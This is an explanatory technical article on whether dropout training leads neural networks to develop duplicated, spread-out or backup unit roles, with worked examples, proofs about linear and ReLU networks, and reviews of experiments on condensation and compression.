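# Why dropout during training might produce redundant feature roles in neural networks

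## What dropout does, and what a redundant role is

Dropout is a method for training artificial neural networks, which consist of successive layers of simple elements called units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step, so the network must produce its output using only the rest.

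Hinton and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, where a network fits patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. The method worked well and spread quickly. If a network relies on one unit for a job, it fails at that job whenever dropout removes the unit. The network could avoid this by giving the job to several units or by keeping a spare. Whether networks actually do this is a question for researchers who study the inside of trained networks, and it is hard to answer, partly because people use "redundant" to mean several different things.

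### One training step

Dropout keeps each unit with probability q, the keep probability, and drops it with probability p = 1 − q, the dropout rate. For each training example, the algorithm draws a random mask with a one for each unit it keeps and a zero for each unit it drops. It multiplies each activation by its mask entry, divides the kept activations by q, then computes the error and updates the weights as usual. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) describes the step in this form.

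For example, a layer of four units might feed a single output, with q = 0.5. The output is the sum of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight, and the correct output is 6.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation after mask and rescaling | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
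| Weight after the update | 0.968 | 2 | 0.952 | −1 |

With every unit on, the layer gives 2 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 6, which is correct. Under the mask, which leaves only units 1 and 3 on, it gives 4 + 6 = 10. The update (squared error, learning rate 0.001) therefore lowers the weights of units 1 and 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, even though the intact layer had no error. The opposite mask, with only units 2 and 4 on, gives 2, so the update raises their weights. Over many masks, these updates do not cancel. Their net effect is the dropout penalty, an extra loss that grows with reliance on any single unit.

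Dividing the surviving units' outputs by q keeps each unit's mean contribution unchanged. When q is 1/2, for example, a unit contributes nothing half the time and double its usual amount the other half. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, describe this procedure as adding zero-mean noise at each unit. After training, the noise stops and every unit runs at its ordinary strength. The original version of dropout instead left surviving units unscaled during training and multiplied the weights by q at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, the standard reference, note that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted.

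### Why the inventors expected it to work

Part of the argument for dropout was that it approximates averaging many models. Combining the predictions of many different models nearly always beats using one, but training many large networks takes a lot of computation. A layer of four units contains 2⁴ = 16 subnetworks, one for each mask, and a network of n units contains 2ⁿ. Dropout trains a random one of them on each example, and they all share the same weights. At test time, the full network approximates their average. In the four-unit layer it matches the average exactly, since the mean of the sixteen masked outputs is 6. An exact match isn't guaranteed in deep networks with nonlinear units, so Srivastava and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They averaged the predictions of randomly sampled subnetworks and needed about 50 samples to match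 the full network's error rate.

This argument already relates to redundancy, though the inventors did not put it that way. Units 1 and 3 form one subnetwork, units 2 and 4 form another, and the two share no units. For both to do the task well, each must have what the task needs, so the layer must hold it twice.

The other part of the case was co-adaptation, the dependence of one unit on particular other units. A unit that is useful only for correcting particular other units has no value in training when dropout keeps removing those units. Unit 4 in the table is a small example. Units 1 to 3 together overshoot the answer by 1, and unit 4 subtracts that 1, which helps when all four units are on. Under dropout, the other three units have eight on-off settings. Switching unit 4 on reduces the error in four of them and increases it in the other four, and the mean squared error is 18 either way.

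Srivastava and colleagues compared this with conspiracies. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs all fifty to play their parts. They wanted networks to have "multiple simpler co-adaptations that achieve the same thing". This is close to a description of redundancy, although they are usually credited with the opposite claim.

Srivastava and colleagues' direct evidence was a visual comparison of hidden units. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST. Each had 256 hidden units, and one used dropout with q = 0.5. The two had similar reconstruction errors. When drawn as images, the ordinary network's units looked like noise, while the dropout network's units resembled edges, strokes and spots. They concluded from these images that dropout breaks up co-adaptation.

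The pictures are suggestive, but they are too weak as evidence for that conclusion. A unit that looks like a stroke could still depend on its neighbours, and nobody tested this by removing them. The same paper also reports a different pattern in restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network, where the ordinary version had sharply defined strokes and the dropout version had coarser features. Helmbold and Long add a theoretical counterexample, proving that in some simple problems, where the right output is just the sum of the inputs, dropout training produces negative weights. Arguably, these weights mean that some units are correcting others, as unit 4 does, so dropout does not always discourage such correction.

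### Independent and redundant at the same time

Fleuret writes in *Dropout*, a set of lecture slides, that dropout "increases independence between units, and distributes the representation". This sounds contradictory because "independence" can mean either that a unit is useful whatever its neighbours do or that it carries different information from them. Dropout encourages the first kind of independence, and a unit that has to be useful alone may well end up carrying the same information as its neighbours.

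Suppose three units encode a yes-or-no fact. They could encode it as parity, where the answer is yes when an odd number of units are on. One unit alone then gives no information about the answer, and recovering it requires all three. Alternatively, each unit could simply equal the answer. A network that moved from parity to this arrangement would make each unit useful without the others, but also redundant, since all three would be copies. In the standard vocabulary, given in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), information is synergistic if only several sources together supply it, redundant if several sources each supply it, and unique if exactly one does.

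A network can also survive losing units without keeping copies of them. Srivastava and colleagues considered the idea that a network would make many copies of each unit and called it "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. Sending four bits three times each takes twelve bits and allows any single error to be corrected. The Hamming code also allows this but takes only seven bits, the original four plus three check bits computed from them.

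Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, offer two measures that separate these cases. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the units, X the whole layer, X₋ᵢ the layer without unit i, and Y the thing they encode. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

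The degree of redundancy r̄ is the number of units that can each supply a typical piece of the information on their own. The degree of vulnerability v̄ is the number of units that are each necessary to recover it. Three copies give r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0, and three-unit parity gives r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3. A message bit in a noiseless Hamming code has r̄ = 1 and v̄ = 0, because only one position shows the bit directly, but the bit can still be recovered if any single position is lost.

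Gutknecht and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of five units and, in some of them, silenced one random unit in one layer on every training pass. Vulnerability in that layer fell roughly a hundredfold, while redundancy rose only moderately, and in the first of the three layers. Switching off a single unit after training lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average in layers that had used dropout, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in ordinary networks. Dropout had made single units dispensable without producing many copies. This was a mild form of dropout, since a network that loses only one unit of five at a time benefits less from copies than one that loses half.

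Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used harsher dropout and found a clearer rise in redundancy. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten units and learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute the parity of both. Redundancy between pairs of hidden units increased on both tasks as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.5. On the copying task, performance held up until more than half the units were removed. On the parity task, the networks remained fragile when the most synergistic units were removed first.

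Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) starts from the common assumption that dropout duplicates information, then compares ten pairs of models with and without it. In the first hidden layer, units in the dropout models shared slightly less information with each other. In *RED* (2021), which compresses networks by merging duplicate neurons, dropout on the last layer of an image classifier let the method remove more parameters on average, though results varied widely between runs. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) describes how dropout can make identical units diverge. They would normally receive identical updates and stay identical, but random masks switch off one while the other learns.

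### Four things called redundancy

Switching off a unit in a trained network is an example of ablation, the removal of a component's contribution after training. Researchers set the contribution to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Ablation resembles dropout, but the weights can adapt to a missing unit only during training.

Removing one component and seeing little damage is the usual sign of redundancy. Unfortunately at least four different situations produce it.

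| Situation | Remove one component | Remove more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated role: several components do the same thing in the intact network | Little damage | The role fails when the last copy goes |
| Role spread thinly: many components each supply a small share | Little damage | Damage grows with each removal |
| Backup role: a component takes over only when another is missing | Little damage, and the backup's output changes | The role fails when the backup goes too |
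| Idle unit: the component contributes nothing | No damage | No damage |

One can check for duplicated roles directly by looking for matching units in the intact network. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, cluster a layer's features by cosine distance, a measure of the angle between two vectors, and count how many fall within a chosen threshold of each other. They found that network size and the choice of activation function mattered most for how many redundant features a network extracts. Srivastava and colleagues advise making a dropout layer wider by a factor of at least 1/q, so a network with dropout may contain more duplicates simply because it is bigger, and a fair comparison must hold the width fixed.

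That kind of search misses a thinly spread role, because the units that share it need not resemble each other. Another test is to predict the feature from one unit, then from two, then from ten. A single unit is enough if the units are duplicates, but if the role is spread, the prediction keeps improving as more units are added. Gutknecht and colleagues point out an intermediate case, in which any two of three units supply the information but no single unit does. Removing one unit then does no harm, even though the layer contains no copies.

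Idle units are the easiest to find because their activation is always zero or their outgoing weights are all zero. Srivastava and colleagues saw very few dead units in restricted Boltzmann machines trained with dropout, compared with ordinary ones. Dropout may therefore reduce this kind of redundancy while increasing another, and a single overall redundancy score could hide both changes.

None of these checks on the intact network will find a backup role, because the backup is not yet doing the job. Finding one requires comparing the other components before and after an ablation. In a simple feed-forward network, units in the same layer compute in parallel from the same input, so unit 2 cannot react when unit 1 is removed, but units in later layers can.

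Such reactions can happen in many places in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. Part of that output comes from attention heads, components that bring in information from other tokens, for instance by copying a name that appeared earlier in the sentence. Because each head's output stays in the residual stream, heads in later layers receive it as part of their input, and their output can change if it is missing. The best-known example is the backup heads that researchers reported in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

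This is why studies of transformers distinguish two effects of a head. Its direct effect is its influence on the final output with every other component held fixed. Its total effect also includes how later components respond. If a head has a large direct effect but removing it does little damage, later components have compensated for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Measures of redundancy between heads do not replace that test. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who recorded the size of each head's output at each token and scored every pair of heads for redundancy and synergy. Removing synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks disproportionately more than removing redundant ones. But two heads whose outputs grow and shrink together may still add different content to the residual stream. The scores also come from the intact model, so they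 would miss a backup head that takes over only when another head is removed.

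## A linear network in which dropout spreads work evenly across units

Dropout's effect on a layer is easiest to see in a linear network, where each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Such a network is too limited for hard tasks because it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but as in real networks, many different arrangements of its hidden units compute the same function. The ordinary loss is the same for all of these arrangements, but the dropout penalty differs among them, and in a linear network one can calculate which arrangement makes it smallest.

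### Deriving the penalty

Mianjy and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of r units. The input is a vector x, and the correct output is y = Mx, where M is a fixed matrix that the network has to learn. Unit i has a vector of incoming weights vᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights uᵢ. Its activation is the weighted sum vᵢ·x, and it adds uᵢ times that activation to the output. The intact network therefore gives

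$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i\,(v_i\cdot x)$$

Dropout multiplies unit i's activation by bᵢ/q, where bᵢ is the unit's mask entry. This factor has mean 1 and variance q(1 − q)/q² = p/q, which is λ.

Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization*, give a short route from here, for the closely related problem of writing one matrix as the product of two others. They use the fact that the mean square of a random quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Here the random quantity is the error under dropout. Its mean is just the error of the intact network, because the masks average out to 1. Its variance is the sum of the units' separate variances, because dropout draws each mask entry independently. Writing ŷ_b for the output under a random mask, E_b for the average over masks and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, the result for a single input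 is

$$\mathbb E_b\|y-\hat y_b\|^2=\|y-\hat y\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|u_i\|^2(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The formula agrees with the earlier four-unit example. That layer's intact error was zero and λ was 1, so the formula gives 2² + 2² + 3² + (−1)² = 18, the same mean squared error as before. If each unit had contributed 1.5 instead, the output would still be 6 but the penalty would be 9.

The remaining step is to average over inputs. Mianjy and colleagues assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The mean of (vᵢ·x)² is then ‖vᵢ‖², so the full training objective is

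$$L_{\text{dropout}}=L+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|u_i\|^2\|v_i\|^2$$

where L is the ordinary loss and the second term is the dropout penalty. Mianjy and colleagues call the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ the importance score of unit i. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes neither its importance nor the function.

The penalty is λ times the sum of the squares of these scores. One unit of importance 2 therefore adds 4λ, while two units of importance 1 add a total of 2λ.

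### One feature shared by many units

Suppose the input is a single number and the network only has to reproduce it, so M = 1. There is one feature, and r units share the job equally. If their total output is s times the input, each contributes s/r, and the loss is

$$(1-s)^2+\frac{\lambda s^2}{r}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = r/(r + λ), where the loss is λ/(r + λ). With p = 0.5, λ is 1, which gives these values.

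| Units | Best total output s | Contribution of each unit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

With dropout, a single unit's loss is lowest when it gives half the right answer, because a larger output would vary too much from mask to mask. Ten units together come close to the right answer and have less than a fifth of the loss. Without dropout, one unit would reach zero loss, and so would ten units with any division of the work.

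The ten units are copies of each other, since they detect the same feature and have the same effect on the output. But none of them is a spare, because a linear network adds its units' contributions together. Removing one of the ten after training lowers the output from 10/11 to 9/11, and removing another lowers it to 8/11, as happens when a role is spread thinly. A copy could fully cover for a missing one only if something later in the network responded to the loss.

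The incentive to copy applies to any linear network. In *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) considered copying every hidden unit and multiplying all the weights by √2/2, or about 0.71. The network still computes the same function. Each unit's squared importance falls to a quarter, but there are twice as many units, so the penalty halves. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. They regarded this as a fault because they had hoped dropout would limit the number of units, and they proposed a dropout rate that rises with the size of the layer.

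This is a very direct argument for redundancy, but it assumes an unlimited supply of new units. In a layer of fixed width, a unit that becomes a copy of another must lose its previous role.

### Equal importance without copies

Mianjy and colleagues prove that all hidden units in a layer of fixed width have the same importance at every global optimum. They call such a network equalised.

Their proof starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Writing aᵢ for the importance of unit i,

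$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{r}a_i^2\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{r}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{r}a_i\Big)^2$$

with equality only when all the aᵢ are the same. For a given total importance, then, equal shares are cheapest. It remains to show that a network can reach equal shares without changing its function. In a linear network it can, because one may replace the hidden units with mixtures of themselves (a rotation of the hidden layer) and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights. Mianjy and colleagues show that every function the network can compute has an equalised version, and give an algorithm for finding it. An uneven network can't be optimal, since its equalised version has the same ordinary loss and a smaller penalty.

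This does not prove that dropout makes copies, as a small example shows. In an autoencoder with tied weights, each unit's outgoing weights equal its incoming weights, so the penalty becomes λ Σ‖uᵢ‖⁴. The example has two units and two features, A and B, and the network should output A with strength 4 and B with strength 1. Here are two ways to do this, with each unit's weights on A and B in brackets.

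| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per unit | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 16λ + 1λ = 17λ |
| Equalised | (1.41, 0.71) | (1.41, −0.71) | 6.25λ + 6.25λ = 12.5λ |

Both networks compute the same function. In the equalised one, each unit supplies half of A and half of B, and the unwanted mixing between the features cancels because the units have opposite signs on B. The units' weight vectors are about 53 degrees apart, so neither unit is a copy of the other.

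The equalised network is still more robust to losing a unit. If each feature has its own unit, removing the unit for A adds a squared error of 16, and removing the unit for B adds 1. In the equalised network, removing either unit adds 6.25. The two units could therefore look like duplicates when units are removed one at a time, even though they are different mixtures of A and B.

When there are more units than features, the penalty can be the same whether units copy single features or mix them. Suppose the two features are equally strong and there are four units. Each feature could have a pair of identical units, or the four units could point in four evenly spaced directions. Both arrangements compute the same function and give every unit equal importance, so they have the same penalty. Equalisation does rule out an idle unit or one that dominates the layer.

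Copies may even be a bad choice if the rest of the network has information about which units are missing. As in the Hamming code, a new combination of inputs is then more useful than a repeat. Bank and Giryes (2018), in *An ETF view of Dropout regularization*, consider an autoencoder whose decoder computes the best reconstruction from the surviving units. They conjecture that the best encoder then spreads its directions as evenly as possible, with the same angle between every pair. In a test with 75 inputs and 150 units, training on reconstruction error reduced the largest overlap between any two units, although it stopped well short of the theoretical minimum.

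### Weak features disappear

The argument so far has held the network's function fixed while changing how its units share the work, but dropout also changes the function. In the one-feature example, it shrank the output from 1 to r/(r + λ). With several features, it shrinks some more than others.

Any matrix M breaks down into separate channels, each of which carries one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of M, and in this setting the channels are the natural candidates for features. Mianjy and colleagues show that dropout keeps the ρ strongest channels, removes the rest, and reduces each surviving strength by the same amount,

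$$\frac{\lambda\rho\,\kappa_\rho}{r+\lambda\rho}$$

where κ_ρ is the average of the ρ largest singular values. The number ρ is the largest one for which σ_ρ is still bigger than this reduction.

In an equalised optimum, the penalty is (λ/r)T², where T is the total strength of all the channels the network represents. Adding a little strength therefore raises the penalty by the same amount in any channel, but it reduces the error more in a strong channel than in a weak one. A feature is worth representing only if its strength exceeds λT/r.

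Applied to the autoencoder with features of strength 4 and 1, the formula gives these optima.

| Dropout rate p | Strength of A | Strength of B | Angle between the two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 4 | 1 | 53° |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 41° |
| 0.3 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 31° |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0 | 0° |

As the dropout rate rises, the weaker feature, B, shrinks and the two units become more alike. At p = 0.4 and above, the network loses feature B entirely and the units are exact copies. A wider layer can avoid this loss. With 20 units instead of two, and p = 0.5, both features survive with strengths of about 3.77 and 0.77. The trade-off between duplicating units and keeping features should therefore matter most in a layer with fewer units than features.

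This describes the best possible network, which training might not find. But Mianjy and colleagues showed that in the tied-weight autoencoder, every local optimum is equalised too, however low the dropout rate. If one unit is more important than another, a slight rotation can move some weight from the stronger to the weaker, which lowers the penalty without changing the ordinary loss. They also trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, at dropout rates of about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5. Averaged over 50 runs, the objective reached the predicted minimum and the variance of the importance scores fell to zero, faster at higher rates. This confirms that the units became equally important, but they didn't measure how similar the units were to each other.

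### Negative weights and a first sign of backups

Helmbold and Long traced the negative weights to dropout in networks that differ from the linear one in two ways. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, and dropout removes inputs as well as hidden units.

The training set has two examples. When all the inputs are 0, the correct output is 0, and when all the inputs are 1, the correct output is 1. Positive weights alone can fit both examples perfectly. But dropout on the inputs varies how many survive from step to step, so a network that adds them up gives a varying output on the second example, where the output should always be 1.

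With two inputs and p = 0.5, an input that is not dropped has the value 2 after rescaling. The table compares a plain sum with a pair of units in which the second has a weight of −1 on the first input. The outgoing weight is ½ in both cases.

| Surviving inputs | ½(x₁ + x₂) | ½[max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)] |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

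The negative weight removes all the variation except in the last row, where no information is left. Helmbold and Long prove that with two inputs, every network with no negative weights has an average dropout loss of at least 1/8. A network built from many copies of the pair in the table, with a small constant added to its output, approaches a loss of 1/10. They prove a similar result for more than 18 inputs. Every optimal network must therefore have some negative weights when the hidden layers are wide enough.

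Helmbold and Long count this as co-adaptation, but the second unit also acts as a backup. It is inactive when both inputs are present and switches on only when the first input is missing, a role that dropout makes worthwhile. In their version for more inputs, each unit stays off unless all the inputs before its own are missing, so the units form a chain of backups. Helmbold and Long don't describe the construction in these terms, but I think it is the clearest small example of how dropout could favour backups over plain copies.

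The theorem shows that the best network has at least one negative weight, but not that training finds this arrangement. Helmbold and Long ran 1,000 trials with five inputs, each time training two networks from the same starting weights, one with dropout and one without. The dropout network ended up with more negative weights in 584 trials, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. This tendency is real but fairly weak, and we can't tell from a count of negative weights whether any of them belonged to a backup.

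### How far the linear result carries over

Adding more linear layers mostly strengthens the pressure to spread work evenly. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) shows that the penalty is still the variance of the output across masks, and that its effective strength rises with depth and the dropout rate but falls with width. At p = 0.5, this strength is 0.1 for one hidden layer of ten units and 0.21 for two such layers. The paper proves that the optimum is equalised if the network has a single output, or if the strongest channel exceeds the next by a wide enough margin. In both cases only one feature remains, so the units in each layer are copies up to scale. The paper leaves the question open for deep linear networks in general.

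Replacing the linear units with ReLUs is a bigger change. If dropout acts only on a single hidden layer, the penalty formula stays almost the same. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* as λ times the sum, over units, of ‖uᵢ‖² times the unit's mean squared activation. This version doesn't require whitened inputs. However, the proof of equalisation no longer works, because rotating a layer of ReLUs changes what the network computes. There may be no equalised ReLU network that computes the required function, in which case training has to trade equal shares against accuracy.

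If dropout also acts on the inputs, even the formula fails. Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs and two hidden units in which the squared error is 64 without dropout and averages 54 with it, so the penalty is negative. Removing a negative input can switch on a ReLU, which changes the average output as well as its variance.

Arora and colleagues reject Helmbold and Long's conclusion and argue that dropout does prevent co-adaptation, but the two groups define the term differently. Arora and colleagues use it to mean that a few units dominate the output, while Helmbold and Long use it to mean that weights compensate for the effects of other weights. A layer could easily have equally important units and still have plenty of compensation, since a unit's importance is the same whether its contribution is positive or negative.

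Arora and colleagues tested their own definition on networks trained to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s, at dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They scored how evenly the units contributed, with 1 meaning equal contributions. Higher dropout rates made contributions more even, as expected from the penalty. Training without dropout also tended to even out contributions, and a given dropout rate had less effect in wider layers.

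## Networks in which dropout makes neurons point the same way

The dropout penalty can be the same for copies and mixtures of features in a linear network, but it often favours copies when the units are nonlinear. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found that units trained with dropout tend to form a few groups, and that incoming weights within each group point in the same direction. They call this condensation. The direction includes the unit's bias, a constant the unit adds to its weighted sum.

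### Why identical outputs have the lowest penalty

Zhang and Xu illustrate the effect with two ReLU units and two training examples. Suppose the network fits both examples exactly. Let o₁ be the pair of outputs that unit 1 contributes on the two examples, o₂ the same for unit 2, and o* the pair of correct answers. Then o₁ + o₂ = o*, and the dropout penalty is ‖o₁‖² + ‖o₂‖², up to a constant factor. If o₁ has a component perpendicular to o*, o₂ must have an opposite component that cancels it. These components raise the penalty without changing the network's output, so minimizing the penalty makes both o₁ and o₂ parallel to o*.

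A little algebra gives a stronger result:

$$\|o_1\|^2+\|o_2\|^2=\tfrac12\|o^*\|^2+\tfrac12\|o_1-o_2\|^2$$

The task fixes the first term on the right. The second depends only on how far apart the two units' outputs are and is zero when they are identical.

For example, suppose the inputs are 1 and 3 and the correct outputs are 2 and 4. A single unit computing max(0, x + 1) gives these outputs, but two units can also produce them together in many ways.

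| | Unit 1's outputs | Unit 2's outputs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit does everything | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | 20 |
| Each unit handles one example | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 20 |
| Parallel but unequal | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 3) | 12.5 |
| Identical | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 10 |

In the second row, the units could be max(0, 3 − x) and max(0, 2x − 2), whose weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions. In the last row, each unit supplies half of max(0, x + 1).

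Identical outputs imply identical directions here because an active ReLU's output is a straight line in x, and two points determine a line. Zhang and Xu mention that a network trained with dropout on a single data point shows no condensation, presumably because the units can give equal outputs at that point while their weights point in many different directions.

The argument also assumes that one unit could fit the data by itself. A ReLU with a one-dimensional input is zero on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other, so it adds one bend to the network's output. If the data require several bends, the units can't all be copies of each other.

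Zhang and Xu's theorem covers this case for networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data exactly. If two units slope away in the same direction and bend at different places between the same two neighbouring training inputs, away from the ends of the range, then some tiny change to the weights lowers the dropout penalty and keeps the fit exact. The same is true if the output switches between curving upwards and curving downwards more often than the data require. The best arrangement therefore limits the number of distinct bends in the interior according to the number of training points, not the number of units. If a very wide network has more active units there than this limit, some must share a bend, making them copies up to scale.

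The theorem describes which exact fits have a lower penalty, but not whether training reaches them. Dropout also usually makes a network fit less accurately, as in the linear case, so an exact fit is an idealisation.

### Experiments with and without dropout

Zhang and Xu's main test used a hidden layer of 1,000 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1). The network had to learn the curve tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6) from sample points. They gave it large random starting weights because a wide network that starts this way can fit its data by changing each weight only slightly. Its units normally keep roughly their starting directions, so any condensation would have to come from something added to ordinary training.

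Trained from the same starting weights, the network fitted the points both with and without dropout. Without dropout, the neurons' directions hardly changed and the learned curve oscillated between the points. With a dropout rate of only 0.1, the neurons that still contributed to the output clustered around a few directions, and the curve was much smoother. Networks with two hidden layers and networks of ReLUs gave similar results.

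In a second experiment, they trained without dropout for 200,000 steps, until the error was small, and then switched dropout on. The network moved away from its solution and condensed. It also condensed when they left every unit on and added the dropout penalty to the loss. This is the paper's strongest evidence about the cause, since it shows that the penalty can cause condensation without random masks.

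To test whether any noise in training would have the same effect, Zhang and Xu trained without dropout on batches of two examples, which makes each update noisy. They saw no significant condensation, which rules out one common kind of noise, although they report only one batch size. Small-batch noise should also differ from dropout because it disappears once the network fits every example, since no example then changes the weights. Dropout still changes the output from step to step, so it continues to favour some exact fits over others.

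The next experiment trained a network of 100 tanh units on 30 examples with ten inputs each. A single tanh unit, the teacher, generated the correct outputs. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the 100 units ended up pointing in only two directions, while without dropout they did not cluster this way. The two directions may amount to just one detector. Changing the sign of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution the same, so units pointing in opposite directions can make the same contribution.

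These conditions favour copying, because the layer has far more units than the task has features and can duplicate features without losing anything useful. A test on real images is more informative. Zhang and Xu trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5. They measured condensation by the effective-neuron ratio, which is the smallest number of directions needed for every unit's weight vector to lie within about 18 degrees of one of them (a cosine similarity above 0.95), divided by the number of units. A layer of 100 units with two directions has a ratio of 0.02, and a layer with no similar units has a ratio of 1.

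They tracked this ratio in two of the convolutional layers, whose units are filters applied at every position in the image. Dropout tended to lower it. Filters in these layers have hundreds of incoming weights, and random vectors of that length are almost always close to perpendicular, so the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio doesn't account for how much each filter contributes to the output, so it could include filters that the network barely uses.

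### Many copies or a narrower network

There are two ways to interpret a group of aligned units. One is that the layer holds many copies of the same detector, which is a duplicated role. The other is that a wide network is acting as a narrow one. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, emphasise the second interpretation, and for ReLUs they show that it is exact. If one unit's incoming weights are α times another's, with α positive, then

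$$a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,w\cdot x)+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)=(\alpha a_1+a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$$

so one unit can replace both. For tanh units this is only approximate, since scaling the incoming weights changes the shape of the response.

Zhang and Xu's results on generalisation fit this second interpretation. They trained networks of 1,000 tanh units to imitate a two-unit teacher network with six parameters. The networks did badly on new inputs when trained without dropout, but with dropout they did well once they had more than six training examples, which is roughly what one would expect of a network as small as the teacher.

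Both interpretations describe the same weights, and the merged network computes the same function as the original when no units are dropped. Merging the copies raises the dropout penalty, however, because the penalty is lower when the computation is split among several neurons. The narrow-network interpretation therefore explains why a condensed network is simple, but not why dropout favours having several copies.

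Even without dropout, removing one unit from a thousand with random directions does little harm. Few of the units are copies, but each contributes only a small part of the output. In these experiments, dropout reduced the number of different detectors and increased the number of copies of each, so it seems to have replaced a role shared among many different units with duplicated roles. A search for matching units would find a large increase in redundancy, but tests that remove single units might show little change. Zhang and Xu measured directions and ran no ablations, so we don't know how much more robust the condensed networks were.

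In a layer with few spare units, copying a feature could leave less room for others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this in small networks that computed the parity of several groups of bits. The study used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each layer's activity into features, then estimated how many features the layer was effectively using. Dropout cut this number by up to half, most sharply in narrow layers, and accuracy fell too. The paper suggests that redundant coding used up the available capacity, which is plausible, but the study's feature count doesn't measure whether the remaining features had more copies.

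Units can also point the same way without being copies. Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on the function x², with an irrelevant second input, y. Some units aligned with the x axis, and so ignored y, at dropout rates of 0.5 and 0.7 but not without dropout. Welper's measure of direction, unlike Zhang and Xu's, leaves out the bias, so aligned units can still switch on at different values of x. Each of these switch-on points bends the network's output, and approximating a parabola takes several bends.

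The unaligned units contributed a different amount from the aligned ones, and Welper suggests that training had effectively switched some units off. If so, dropout left idle units in a ReLU network, which cannot happen at the optimum of the linear network.

### Counting mergeable units in ResNet-56

The compression study *RED* offers a different test, because its method looks for units to merge. The researchers retrained ResNet-56, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with several dropout rates on the last layer, and repeated the experiment ten times. They had expected dropout to make the units more diverse.

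Two trained units almost never have identical weights, so the method first rounds every weight to one of a small number of common values. It then reduces the network in three steps. The first merges units whose rounded weights are identical. The second merges units that are similar, as far as it can without reducing accuracy. The third simplifies convolutional filters that contain the same spatial pattern at different strengths. In the ordinary ResNet-56, the first step removed 58% of the parameters, the second raised the total to 78%, and the third raised it to 85%.

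With dropout, the first step removed more, as noted earlier, but the advantage shrank after the second step and disappeared after the third.

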